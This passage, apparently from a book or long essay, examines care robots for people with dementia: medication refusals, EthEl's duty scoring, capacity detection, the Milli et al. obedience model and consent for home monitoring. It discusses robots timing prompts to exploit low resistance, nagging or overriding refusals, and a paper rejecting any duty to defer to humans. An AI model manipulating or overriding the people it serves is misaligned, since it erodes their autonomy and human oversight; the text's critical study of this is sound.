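Withholding help to preserve skill has a drawback, since some of the people Meng and colleagues interviewed were tired of being made to think. The man who couldn't change his own reminder also said that the system kept asking him questions when he was already exhausted, until he no longer wanted to use it. He wanted to chat and get information like anyone else. Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues, in *Autonomy and Dignity for Elderly Using Socially Assistive Technologies*, suggest letting users say when they want to do a task themselves. A user should also be able to say that she just wants the answer today. She will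 eventually lose many of these skills to dementia anyway, and she may prefer to save her energy for the ones she enjoys.

### Is a well-timed prompt a hidden nudge?

A nudge changes how a choice is presented to someone in a way that predictably affects what she chooses, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to take. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is the usual example. A spoken prompt seems more open because the person hears it and can ignore it, but she doesn't know why it came at that moment or in those words.

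Suppose a robot learns that Ruth nearly always agrees to a bath at ten in the morning, after two songs by a singer she loves, and usually refuses at four. From then on, it plays the songs and asks her at ten. If the robot chose that time because her resistance was lowest then, she has lost something, even though nobody lied to her and she could still say no.

A defender would reply that good carers do this too, and that every question has to be asked at some time. That is true, and ten o'clock may also be when Ruth is most alert and best able to decide. The objection is much stronger if she agrees at ten because the music has made her dreamy. The robot records a yes in both cases. Someone could tell which case it is by asking her at ten, without the music, what she thinks about having a bath, and by checking whether she is content once she is in it.

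The makers could reduce the problem by having the robot ask Ruth at the times when she understands best, even if she then refuses more often. They would have to measure her understanding, which is harder than counting how often she agrees. They could also let Ruth or her family see what the robot has learned about persuading her, in plain sentences such as "Ruth usually agrees after music."

COACH had a simple version of this knowledge in its hidden state for responsiveness, an estimate of the kind of prompt a person was likely to follow. COACH prompted people at a sink, so the worst result was that someone used soap they didn't want. A company that sells meal kits could use the same estimate to decide when to ask a person for their card number.

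## What should a robot do when the person refuses?

At eight in the morning, Ruth's robot brings her a glass of water and a heart tablet. It tells her what the tablet is for, and she says no. The robot mustn't hide the tablet in her porridge without the full procedure for covert medication, but it has other options:

- accept the refusal and take the tablet away
- ask her why
- try again later
- tell a nurse
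- insist, by repeating the request or keeping back her breakfast until she gives in

The robot should usually ask why first, because asking takes almost no time. Ruth may say she has already had her tablet, and if a carer gave it to her at seven, a second dose could harm her.

Some medicines can safely be offered again later, such as a cholesterol tablet taken at noon instead of eight. But AACE's *Time Critical Medications* (2024), a list for British ambulance crews, includes blood thinners and medicines for diabetes, epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. It warns that even a 30-minute delay can matter for people with Parkinson's. Before delaying a heart tablet, a robot therefore has to identify whether it is a cholesterol tablet or a blood thinner.

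Insisting is the only response that directly overrides Ruth's refusal. A household robot can't physically force her to swallow a tablet, but it can keep asking long after a human would have given up. If she takes the tablet just to make the robot stop asking, she hasn't consented to it.

### How EthEl weighed a refusal

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, made an early attempt to program these choices. Their prototype from the 2000s, EthEl ("ethical eldercare"), reminded a patient to take medicine and worked out when to report a refusal to an overseer, usually a doctor. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, describes putting the same principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that brought the patient the medicine and emailed the overseer when necessary.

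EthEl balanced the duties to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each possible action got a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The doctor entered the time the medicine was due, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how many hours each effect would take. The software used these figures to update the scores as time passed.

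The Andersons also needed a rule for when the duties conflict. They took a common dilemma in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Their scoring allowed 18 cases of this dilemma. They gave a learning program the right answers to four of them, drawn from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the same four answers reversed as examples of mistakes.

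The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. It started with a rule under which any action was better than any other, then added conditions until the rule covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The final rule was to challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or sacrifice a great deal of benefit. In the other 14 cases, the rule gave the answer that the Andersons took to be the ethicists' consensus. EthEl then used the rule for its own choices, notifying the overseer instead of trying again.

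The philosophy paper *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* considers a patient called Edith, whose medicine is an hour late but who could safely wait a few hours more. A reminder now would do no good and would be slightly disrespectful, but the danger grows later. The table gives the scores in the order harm, benefit and autonomy. The paper scores silence only at the first stage, so the later scores for silence are assumptions, based on EthEl lowering them as the scores for reminding rose.

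| Stage | Remind | Stay silent | Total for reminding | Total for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour late, no danger yet | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| Considerable threat | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Greatest threat | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | 3 | −2 |

EthEl stays silent at the first stage and reminds her at the other two. If she keeps refusing, it similarly compares notifying the overseer with not notifying.

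The paper adds up the scores, but the Andersons' rule compares the actions one duty at a time, which can change the answer. Suppose that missing a tablet would do slight harm and sacrifice no benefit. Reminding scores 0 in total (1, 0, −1) and silence scores 1 (−1, 0, 2), so adding favours silence. The Andersons' rule favours a reminder, because any harm is enough to justify one once a decision counts as less than fully autonomous.

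In the paper's version of the story, EthEl reminds Edith every five minutes for two hours, or about 24 times, before it considers notifying anyone. Most people would call that nagging. The Andersons accept that reminding someone too often violates that person's autonomy. In slides for a later system, Anderson and Anderson (2017) score a reminder at 0 for autonomy, a warning at −1 and notifying the overseer at −2. The score for a reminder has thus changed from −1 to 0, which shows how much these numbers depend on the designers' judgement.

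### The experts' cases

EthEl learned only from professionals' views about when to press a patient. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, argues that it is unclear who counts as an expert in ethics, and that the values should come from the people the decisions affect. Misselhorn also thinks that EthEl's three duties are too few, because they omit privacy and bodily integrity, and that its rule can't adapt to what a particular patient cares about.

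The doctor's figures add to the paternalism. Suppose Edith's pill makes her so dizzy that she spends the day in a chair, and she would rather accept a higher risk of a stroke. Unless the doctor has subtracted the dizziness from the pill's benefit, EthEl will count her refusal as a loss to her that grows over time.

The Scientific American version also drops a limit in the original rule, which applied only to decisions that weren't fully autonomous. The Andersons assume in the article that the patient is a competent adult, but they don't make that a condition of the rule. Under this rule, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. The doctor enters nothing about the patient's ability to decide, so the robot would press a capable patient just as hard as one who mistook the tablet for a button.

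The Andersons say that machines shouldn't decide by themselves in situations where ethicists disagree. Ethicists disagree about fluctuating capacity, so by the Andersons' own standard EthEl shouldn't have the final say over Ruth.

Misselhorn proposes a robot that learns its user's values. Designers would first interview older people to find out which values matter in care. Each user would then choose between options in various scenarios, and the robot would keep adjusting as the user rated its decisions. It would intervene less with a user who ranked autonomy above health. Nobody had built this system when Misselhorn described it.

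Ruth could do the training on lucid mornings. The continuing adjustments are riskier, because if she rates the robot at dusk, it will learn the preferences she has at dusk. Somebody would have to choose which ratings count, and that brings back the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser.

### Can a machine tell whether she has capacity?

Even doctors find it difficult to judge capacity. In 1997 Marson and colleagues showed five doctors videotaped capacity interviews with 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people. The doctors agreed 98 per cent of the time about the healthy people but only 56 per cent of the time about the people with Alzheimer's, which is little better than chance.

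Structured interviews help assessors agree on whether a person has capacity. Cairns and colleagues reported in 2005 that two assessors who separately interviewed the same psychiatric inpatients reached an agreement score of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In a 2011 review, Sessums and colleagues found that doctors in ordinary practice recognised only 42 per cent of patients who lacked capacity, but were usually right when they judged that someone lacked it.

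Most automated methods detect signs of dementia rather than assess whether a person can make a particular decision. In the 2020 ADReSS challenge, researchers competed to detect Alzheimer's disease from recordings of 156 people describing a picture. Half of the speakers had the disease. The best entry classified 89.6 per cent of the 48 test recordings correctly. In 2022, Agbavor and Liang used the language model GPT-3 on a later version of the task and reported about 80 per cent accuracy.

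In 2024 Amini and colleagues analysed transcripts of interviews with 166 people who had mild cognitive impairment. Their software predicted with 78.5 per cent accuracy who would develop Alzheimer's disease within six years. Mild impairment is harder to detect. In a 2024 challenge to detect it from English and Chinese speech, the organisers' baseline system scored about 59 per cent, when guessing would score 50. Home sensors give slower and less direct evidence. In 2012 Dodge and colleagues linked slow or declining walking speeds to some forms of mild impairment, using motion sensors in the homes of 93 older people.

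None of these measures capacity. Newer models may be more accurate, but even a perfect dementia detector would flag every refusal Ruth made, including the well-considered ones.

To build software that detects capacity, researchers would need recordings of people making particular decisions, with a skilled assessor's judgement of the person's capacity to make each one. If the assessors often disagree, the software will learn from unreliable labels, and nobody will know with confidence how accurate it is. Its designers would also have to stop it from treating the refusal itself as a sign of incapacity, as the first CDM ruling did.

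A robot could still gather useful evidence by asking Ruth what the tablet is for, what might happen if she doesn't take it and why she would rather not, then saving her exact words for a nurse. It could also notice if she is much drowsier or more confused than she was yesterday. That might be delirium, which would be a good reason to fetch someone quickly, whatever she said about the tablet.

### How often would a detector be wrong?

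Imagine that somebody does build a capacity detector and that it is right 80 per cent of the time, both for people who have capacity and for people who lack it. Suppose also that capacity is absent in 30 per cent of refusals. Out of 100 refusals:

- 30 come from people who lack capacity, and the detector flags 24 of them
- 70 come from people who have capacity, and the detector wrongly flags 14 of them

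The detector therefore flags 38 people, 14 of whom (about 37 per cent) were entitled to refuse. It also misses six people who lacked capacity.

The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how common incapacity is. If the person lacks capacity in 10 of every 100 refusals, the detector flags eight of those correctly and 18 of the others wrongly, so 69 per cent of its flags are mistakes. This could be true on Ruth's good mornings. A care home that tested the detector mainly on residents with advanced dementia would get a far better impression of it, because a smaller share of its flags would be wrong.

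On the review's figures, doctors assessing the original 100 refusals would judge that about 16 people lacked capacity and be wrong about four of them, or roughly 23 per cent. They would also miss 17 of the 30 who lacked it. The machine finds more of the people who can't decide, but it also overrides more people who can.

### What would justify overriding her?

The reasoning behind the threshold for prompting also works here, with a possible gain and a possible wrong in place of the two costs. Let *p* be the probability that Ruth lacks capacity for this decision. Let *B* be the benefit of overriding her if she does, and *C* the wrong of overriding her if she doesn't. Accepting her refusal counts as zero. The expected value of overriding is:

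*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so overriding comes out ahead only when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the wrong and the benefit are equally large, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the wrong is three times as large, it is 75 per cent. After a flag from the imaginary detector, the probability that Ruth lacks capacity is 24 out of 38, or 63 per cent, which meets only the first threshold. The flag is enough only if the wrong is less than about 1.7 times the benefit.

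A second flag would raise the probability to 87 per cent if the detector's errors were independent, but they probably aren't. If Ruth's hearing aid is out and she answers the wrong question, she will probably do the same when the robot asks again.

The benefit of overriding a refusal also has to be measured against the best alternative. Suppose a nurse can come in half an hour, and waiting would reduce the tablet's benefit by a twentieth. Overriding Ruth now gains only that twentieth. If the wrong of overriding her is as large as the tablet's whole benefit, the threshold rises to 95 per cent, and a single flag falls far short of that. In an ordinary care home, this is a strong argument for fetching somebody.

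Even if Ruth certainly lacked capacity, overriding her might not be justified. *B* includes her distress and any loss of trust, and if those outweigh the good that the tablet does, *B* is negative and no value of *p* can justify overriding her. English law reaches a similar result through its best interests test. In a 2015 case, *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B*, doctors wanted to amputate part of a 73-year-old man's severely infected leg. He had a long-standing mental illness, lacked capacity and was likely to die without the operation, but he firmly opposed it. Mr Justice Peter Jackson visited him in hospital and ruled that operating against his wishes wouldn't be in his best interests. A refused heart tablet is a far smaller matter, but it raises the same question of how much the treatment would benefit the person once the harm from force or pressure is included.

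Some people will object to the whole calculation. If *B* is 99 times as large as *C*, the threshold is 1 per cent, and the robot would override a woman who is 98 per cent likely to be capable. In law, a capable adult may refuse treatment even if she will die as a result. Her right to refuse protects her precisely when other people think the benefits of treating her are overwhelming. Sorell and Draper defend this right for older people without cognitive impairment, including the right to make mistakes and take the consequences.

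Setting *C* at infinity doesn't work either, because it raises the threshold to 100 per cent. Nobody is ever certain about another person's capacity, so nobody could ever give a confused patient a tablet she had pushed away. The Mental Capacity Act avoids this by requiring only a reasonable belief that she lacks capacity, but carers must take reasonable steps to check her capacity before they consider benefits at all. On this view, the formula might help to choose between ways of treating someone who has been properly assessed, but a large benefit can't make up for a poor assessment.

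Buchanan and Brock, whose cases trained EthEl, took a middle position, arguing that a patient should have to show better decision-making ability when her choice is more dangerous. Many doctors find this natural, and it explains why nobody assesses a patient who agrees to take an aspirin. Its weakness is that a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, which comes close to punishing her for disagreeing.

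*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* goes much further in the other direction, arguing that a mature artificial agent may eventually need only one duty, to produce enough expected welfare. It rejects a standing duty to defer to humans because human judgement is prone to bias. On this theory, *C* is just the unhappiness that overriding someone causes. That fits Ruth's case poorly, because she might forget within the hour that anyone overrode her, and her bad memory would then lower *C* and make it easier to justify ignoring her.

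### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues mathematically that robots should sometimes disobey. It models a person who gives orders to a robot that has the same goal as she does. She knows what she values, which the robot doesn't at first but can learn from her orders. She usually picks the better option but sometimes errs at random, mostly when the options are close.

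A robot that always obeys can do only as well as the person's orders. Another kind of robot uses her orders to estimate how much she values each feature of an outcome, such as comfort or health, then takes the action that best serves that estimate. Milli and colleagues proved that, with a correct model and ideal reasoning, the second robot never does worse on average than the first, and does better unless the person makes no errors. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones.

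A disobedient robot's eventual advantage is larger for people who make more errors, such as people with dementia. But their orders are also worse evidence of what they value, so the robot takes longer to learn, and Ruth would have to live with its mistakes in the meantime.

The result also depends on whether the robot's model includes everything that matters to her. In simulations with ten features, when Milli and colleagues removed some from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that simply followed orders.

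The Australian man who skipped his diuretic before outings shows how this could happen. Suppose the tablet's benefit to his heart is worth 2 to him, but looking for toilets all day makes him worse off by 3. He is then better off by 1 if he skips it. If a robot's model includes only his heart, the robot will calculate that making him take the tablet benefits him by 2, when it actually leaves him worse off by 1. Under that model, his refusal can only be a mistake or a wish for a weaker heart. If the robot's designers have ruled out such a wish, it won't accept even his first refusal. COACH's model similarly had no state for someone who would rather not wash.

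As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey every order during a trial period, ten orders long in their simulation, and check how often its model would have led it to follow a person's first order. If it rarely would have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it was complete. If Ruth repeatedly refuses and her robot can't explain why, its makers should doubt the model before they doubt her judgement.

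The mathematics fits dementia badly in other ways. It assumes that the person's values stay fixed and that her errors are random, but someone who believes her tablets are poison makes the same error every day. The robot would infer from her refusals that she hates the tablets, and it would have no way to represent a false belief about them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that human errors aren't really random. Their measure of success also counts only outcomes, so it leaves out any wrong in overriding someone. They conclude that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

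The kind of order the robot disobeys also matters. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot that can't access or manage its user's financial data even if she asks it to. That frustrates her, but it does nothing to her body, and she can still ring the bank. A robot that keeps pressing someone to take a pill is doing something to her that she has refused, and needs a much stronger justification.

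### Four policies for a refused tablet

| Policy | What happens when Ruth says no | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey | The robot takes the tablet away and tells nobody | A confused refusal could go unnoticed for weeks |
| Obey but report | It takes the tablet away and sends a message | Nobody may read the message in time, and she loses some privacy |
| Delay and escalate | It asks why, tries again once if the medicine allows, then calls a person to talk to her | It needs someone who can come |
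| Override only in emergencies | It accepts ordinary refusals but acts against her wishes when her life is in danger | Somebody has to define an emergency |

The first policy suits someone with reliable capacity who wants only a reminder. It is too weak for Ruth, who might refuse her blood thinner every day for a month because she thinks the robot is a salesman.

A product already on sale comes close to the second. According to GrandCare's *Medication Reminders*, a help page for a home monitoring system, a user who asks for a reminder later gets another one after 15 minutes. If she refuses, the system doesn't prompt her again until her next medicine is due. Families can set it to notify a caregiver when she hasn't reported taking a dose. This is more respectful than 24 reminders in two hours. However, the page describes the same response to every refusal, and a missed blood thinner shouldn't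 go unaddressed until a daughter checks her phone after work.

Reporting refusals also changes the user's relationship with the robot. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, discussed invented cases with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers in 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands. In one case, Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers, likes the robot's reminders about antibiotics but resists its reminders to raise her leg, and she isn't honest with her nurse about how much she moves. A robot that reported her refusals would expose this. She should know from the start if it will report them, and she might reasonably agree to reports about the antibiotics but not about her leg. Who else may agree to reports on her behalf is a separate question.

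Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. This argument has some merit in Marie's case, because her ulcers could eventually stop her walking. But the principle is dangerous to build into a robot, because almost any medicine can be said to protect someone's future autonomy. The argument is also weaker for someone with advancing dementia, who may have little autonomy left to protect.

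For Ruth, delaying and escalating is the best of the four options. The robot asks why she doesn't want the tablet and corrects any simple misunderstanding. If a pharmacist has marked the medicine as safe to delay, the robot comes back once, perhaps after breakfast. If she still refuses, it calls a nurse and passes on what she said. The nurse can check whether the tablet is the right one, assess her capacity if there is reason to doubt it, and accept the refusal if it stands.

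Calling a nurse after each refusal takes staff time. Suppose a home has 40 residents who each take medicine three times a day and refuse 5 per cent of doses. The robots would call a nurse six times a day, which would take an hour at ten minutes a visit. The home could reduce this by having the robots call immediately about time-critical medicines and save the other refusals for a single daily review.

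The emergency policy is best used as an addition to escalation, and it should allow the robot only a narrow set of actions. If Ruth collapses with chest pain and tells the robot not to bother anyone, it should call an ambulance and unlock the door, but it shouldn't give her any medicine she has refused. Missing one tablet would hardly ever count as such an emergency.

Sorell and Draper suggest that the user may even have to decide what counts as an emergency. Another invented case from the focus groups shows how hard that is. Louis, who is 75, falls regularly, usually gets up by himself and doesn't let the robot alert his relatives. After one fall he couldn't get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him. Some participants in every group thought the relatives' interests could count too. Louis could keep most of his control by agreeing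 that the robot will call someone only if he is still on the floor after ten minutes. Ruth could make a similar agreement on a good morning.

At night, or in a private house, the robot's call may go unanswered. The robot should then try the next person on a list and, for a time-critical medicine, an out-of-hours medical service. Ruth's refusal should stand while it waits. If the robot could override her whenever nobody picked up, residents of the homes with the fewest staff would have their refusals overridden most often.

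## Who may agree to monitoring on someone else's behalf?

A robot that calls a nurse about Ruth's refusal has to watch her and tell someone else what she did. If she can understand what the robot records and who will see it, she decides whether to allow this. If she can't, under English law the decision falls to an attorney or deputy with authority over her care. If there isn't one, the people who look after her must decide in her best interests. Being next of kin or paying for the robot doesn't give her daughter the power to consent for her.

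### From the sales contract to the living room

Rowlands (2026) recounts in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* how Steven Blum monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away through Sensi, a device that listens to sounds in the home. It picks up coughs, toilet flushes and bits of private conversation. Blum sought his father's consent, but he asks in his article whether a man of 86 can understand what he is agreeing to. Understanding this would be much harder for someone with dementia.

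Sensi's customer is a business, typically a home care agency, which leases the equipment under the company's *Terms and Conditions* (2026). According to Sensi's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the device takes minutes to plug in, and the company's clients include people with dementia. The software learns the usual sounds of the home and alerts the agency to anything out of the ordinary, such as distress, a suspected fall or "an exceptional care moment". Relatives can also receive texts or emails about distress. Under the terms, Sensi is not an emergency service, and agencies should not rely on its insights for any decision about a patient.

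The agency alone is responsible for getting everyone's consent. Sensi supplies sample wording in which whoever switches on the recording consents "for yourself and any other person entering your premises". The same passage forbids recording anyone without that person's permission. A visiting neighbour is therefore supposed to have agreed through her host, who may not remember the device is there. Under the same wording, users must keep the device out of bedrooms and bathrooms, but it still picks up sound from other rooms, including toilet flushes.

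The *Frequently Asked Questions* tell families that they can turn the device off at any time, but that "there is no need to", because it is "completely transparent" until it detects an anomaly. "Transparent" here must mean unnoticeable, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in a discussion of consent. The sample wording tells relatives how to stop the text messages, but the sample notice for the person in the home doesn't say how to stop the recording.

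### Where their interests part

A daughter, an agency and a manufacturer can all sincerely want the older person to be safe but still want to use the robot's microphone for different purposes.

| Who | What monitoring offers them | Possible conflict with what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Early warning and less worry | She may prefer to keep a fall to herself |
| Care workers | Help in a crisis, or a defence against a false accusation | They may stop chatting freely with her |
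| Care agency | Knowledge of what happens between visits | It could replace visits with alerts, or use alerts to sell her more care |
| Vendor | Income, and perhaps data for new products | It gains from recording more of her life for longer |

Relatives can find it hard to see that their wishes conflict with those of the older person. *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that Michael Nassirian, a former Microsoft executive, built a camera-free monitoring system after his mother-in-law was hurt in a fall and told no one. To a son-in-law, her silence looks like missing information that sensors could supply. But some people keep quiet about a fall because they think it is their own business, or because they expect their children to start looking at care homes. Even without a camera, a sensor that reports a change in routine takes away their choice to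 keep quiet.

Care workers also have reason to be wary. Sensi says its device isn't there to grade them, but it also promises to recognise exceptional care, which it could hardly do without assessing them. Its founder writes in *Care Unfiltered* that the idea for the company came from discovering abuse at a daughter's daycare, so watching the people who provide care was part of the purpose from the start.

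### What consent requires when memory fails

IEEE's *How the AgeTech Industry Is Navigating Consent and Autonomy* defines consent as genuinely understanding and agreeing to how technology monitors one's life. A signature shows at most that Ruth understood and agreed on the day she signed. That may be enough for a hip operation, which happens once, but a camera records her every day, including days when she would have refused.

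Explaining it again needn't take long. Ruth has to know what the camera records, who can see the pictures, when it is on and how to stop it. Her daughter could show Ruth on her phone how the camera sees her sitting in her armchair, which would probably teach her more than a page about video analytics.

If a person with dementia can't follow even a simple explanation of the monitoring, her behaviour is still evidence of whether she accepts it. In 2007 the nursing researcher Jan Dewing described process consent, a method for research with people who have dementia. Researchers first learn from people who know the participant how she usually shows that she is content or uneasy. They then ask for her agreement at each session and keep watching for signs that she has changed her mind. Staff could do the same with a camera by noticing whether she covers it, avoids the room or lowers her voice.

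English law already gives such signs legal weight in research. Under the Mental Capacity Act, researchers generally can't do anything to which a participant who lacks capacity appears to object, unless they mean to protect her from harm or reduce her pain. If she indicates that she wants to stop, they must withdraw her. The Act has no matching rule for monitoring in ordinary care, where her objection is one factor in a best interests decision. A woman could therefore leave a camera trial by showing that she dislikes the camera, but still be monitored by the same camera for years as part of her care.

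Signs can be misread. If Ruth unplugs a listening device, she may be objecting to it, or she may want the socket for her radio, so somebody should ask her. The worst response would be for the system to report a fault and the agency to send a worker to plug it back in, because that would treat a possible refusal as a technical problem.

A proxy's authority is narrower than many families assume. In England, a lasting power of attorney for property and finances might let Ruth's daughter buy a camera with Ruth's money, but she needs one for health and welfare to agree to its use in Ruth's care. She can use that power only when Ruth can't make the decision herself, and she must act in Ruth's best interests, so her own peace of mind isn't a sufficient reason. She can't consent for Ruth's visitors or carers.

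These limits are hard to apply to a device that runs all day. At eleven in the morning Ruth may understand the camera and refuse it, and her daughter can't overrule her. By dusk she may have no idea what it is. One answer is to record only after six in the evening, if someone has properly decided that this is in her interests. That avoids filming her during the hours when she can refuse, but it doesn't settle whether her morning refusal should also apply in the evening.

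### How an open camera becomes a hidden one

Suppose staff install a camera in Ruth's sitting room on Monday with her agreement. They point it out and put a notice beneath it. By Thursday she thinks the camera is a thermostat and no longer reads the notice. Nobody has lied to her or hidden anything, but she talks to her sister about money in front of the camera as she would if it were hidden behind the books. Whether monitoring is covert depends on what she knows now, not on what the installer intended.

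Even regular reminders may achieve little. If staff mention the camera to Ruth every day at breakfast and she remembers it for two hours, she is unaware of it for the other 22. A small, silent sensor is more pleasant to live with than one that blinks, but it is also easier to forget because it gives her nothing to notice.

Designers could fit a shutter that the person being monitored can close by hand, or a light that comes on when somebody is watching. If the watcher is her daughter, a photograph of the daughter beside the lens, with the words "I can see you here", might work better than a legal notice. But some people with dementia already believe that strangers are spying on them, and a daily reminder that someone is watching could make their fear worse.

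If staff can't keep a resident aware of a camera without distressing her, they should admit that the monitoring has become covert. England's procedure for giving medicine covertly doesn't apply to cameras, but it is a reasonable model. Following it would require a meeting that includes someone who can speak for her, a reason for using this particular device, and a date for reviewing it. Those present might well find that a bed sensor would be enough.

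### What people want, and what their relatives expect

Relatives often leave the person largely out of the decision. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, describe an earlier study of Meals on Wheels recipients and the relatives who supported them. Parents and adult children disagreed about how and when to use location trackers, home sensors and web cameras. The children thought discussing these devices with their parents would be complicated, and most expected to involve them only minimally. They also underestimated how well their parents could understand the technology. Berridge and Turner (2024), in *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age*, call it a widespread misperception that people with mild to moderate dementia can't or don't want to take part in decisions about their care.

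A survey reported by Berridge and colleagues gives some evidence about what would make monitoring more acceptable. Experts on technology for older people had proposed ways to reduce the risks of monitoring, such as letting the person pause a device or reminding her what it collects. In the survey, 825 adults with an average age of 64 rated five of the most popular proposals and considered them very important. Of these adults, 201 had memory problems or had seen a doctor about their memory. The survey measured only what people say they would want, so it can't show whether a woman who forgets the camera would remember to pause it.

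The researchers used these findings to build Let's Talk Tech, a web application that a person with mild dementia completes together with a relative or other main supporter. It covers location tracking, sensors in the home, web cameras and artificial companion robots. It explains what each technology does, along with its main benefits and risks, and prompts the pair to talk about them. The person with dementia then records whether she would accept the technology, refuse it or accept it on conditions. The tool also offers alternatives that don't use the technology, so that refusing a camera doesn't seem to mean refusing help. The pair get a written summary, which they can change later.

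In the pilot, 33 pairs enrolled and 29 finished, all of them living together. All 29 completed the four topics without a researcher present, mostly in one sitting. About half felt some discomfort because the questions made them think about decline or becoming a burden, but all said the conversation was worth it. One person with dementia rated the tool unhelpful, while 20 of the 24 who answered found it helpful or extremely helpful. Three thought it was slanted in favour of technology, and none thought it was slanted against it.

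*Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2023) compared people's answers before and after they used the tool. Afterwards, supporters understood each technology better, knew more about the preferences of the person with dementia and felt readier to make decisions. *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022) found that people with dementia also reported understanding the technologies better, though supporters improved more on several measures. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may come from being asked the same questions twice. Veeva's *The Let's Talk Tech Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use* describes a randomised trial comparing the tool with usual care in 120 pairs, which should be a fairer test. The trial is expected to finish in April 2026, according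 to MediFind's *Mechanistic Study of the Let's Talk Tech Dyadic Behavioral Intervention*.

The pilot's sample is a bigger limitation for families like Ruth's. All but one of the supporters were spouses, and nearly everyone was white. The pilot therefore shows that the tool works for couples who share a home, but the recorded disagreements were between parents and children. An adult son who monitors from another city, unlike a spouse at home, doesn't have to live with the camera.

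Timing matters too. Some participants couldn't picture themselves needing a tracker, and members of 12 pairs wanted more scenarios about the future. A few days after using the tool, between four and six of the 29 people with dementia couldn't remember it well enough to answer particular questions about it, so they might well have forgotten what they had agreed to. The written summary helps only if somebody shows it to them again.

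One supporter thought her partner should have used the tool earlier, when he would have had better judgement, taken more account of the demands on her and worried less about feeling judged by a camera. She may have been right about his judgement. But the answers she expected would also have made her life easier, and disliking the feeling of being judged is a good reason to refuse a camera. His present answer should still be considered, even if an earlier one would have been better informed.

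The next difficulty is who may read the summary. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025), another 15 pairs used the tool. Ten of the supporters wanted to share the summary with family and eight with clinicians. Of 32 clinicians, 30 wanted to receive their patients' summaries, and 25 wanted them in the electronic health record. Sharing the summary could stop a daughter from installing a camera her mother had refused. But a supporter's wish to share it isn't the patient's permission, and a tool about controlling one's own information should also include a question for the patient about who may read her summary.

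### Robots that report on patients and carers

In Jenkins and Draper's focus groups, which discussed Marie's ulcers and Louis's falls, older people were the group most willing to let a robot pass health information to professionals. Some said there was little point in having the robot otherwise. Others called such monitoring unethical or compared it to Big Brother. One professional carer suggested a gentler method, in which the nurse and patient look at the robot's printout together. Marie would then see the same information as the nurse and could explain why she hadn't raised her leg.

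A robot can also report on the people who provide care. It might record that a nurse skipped a visit, or that a son keeps pouring drinks that interfere with his father's medicine. Jenkins and Draper think it legitimate to use robots against neglect and poor care, but they recognise that an older person who knows the robot is checking on her carer may start to distrust the carer. One professional disliked having a machine in the room that others could have "programmed at all times to turn against me".

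They argue that relatives' interests also deserve weight, sometimes more than the older person's. Louis gambles online, and his family might have to deal with his debts. Some professional carers suspected that children in such cases were protecting their inheritance, while some older participants thought the family's concern was fair. Several people wanted Louis's sons to decide rather than his daughters-in-law, even though the women did much of the caring. That preference is a poor guide to authority, because English law gives a son no more right to consent than a daughter-in-law, and the person who visits every day may know much better what Louis would accept.

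The argument that carers may limit autonomy now to protect it later also applies to cameras. Families make this argument when they think the only alternative to a camera in a private house is a care home.

A camera is certain to take away some of an older person's privacy, but a family can't assume it will keep that person at home. In the large British trial of telecare, the full package didn't significantly delay the move into residential care. A relative who argues that a camera will preserve someone's freedom should be able to name that freedom, such as staying in their own house through the winter, and agree to remove the camera if it isn't helping.

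Jenkins and Draper propose settling the terms of monitoring in advance and letting the older person revisit them. They admit that a forceful relative could reprogram a robot that is flexible enough to suit each user. Some participants expected that parents pressured in this way would give up the device altogether. A sensible compromise would let the user reduce the monitoring on her own but require her agreement, or a proper decision on her behalf, before anyone increases it.

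### Cameras that families hide

The case for hidden cameras is strongest when someone with dementia can't report how they are treated in private. In 2011 Jane Worroll hid a camera in a clock in her mother's room at a London care home that inspectors had rated excellent. Her mother was 80 and had Alzheimer's disease. The footage showed a care worker hitting her, and a court later sent him to prison for 18 months. A visible camera might have deterred him, but it might also have led him to hit her in the bathroom, where it couldn't record him.

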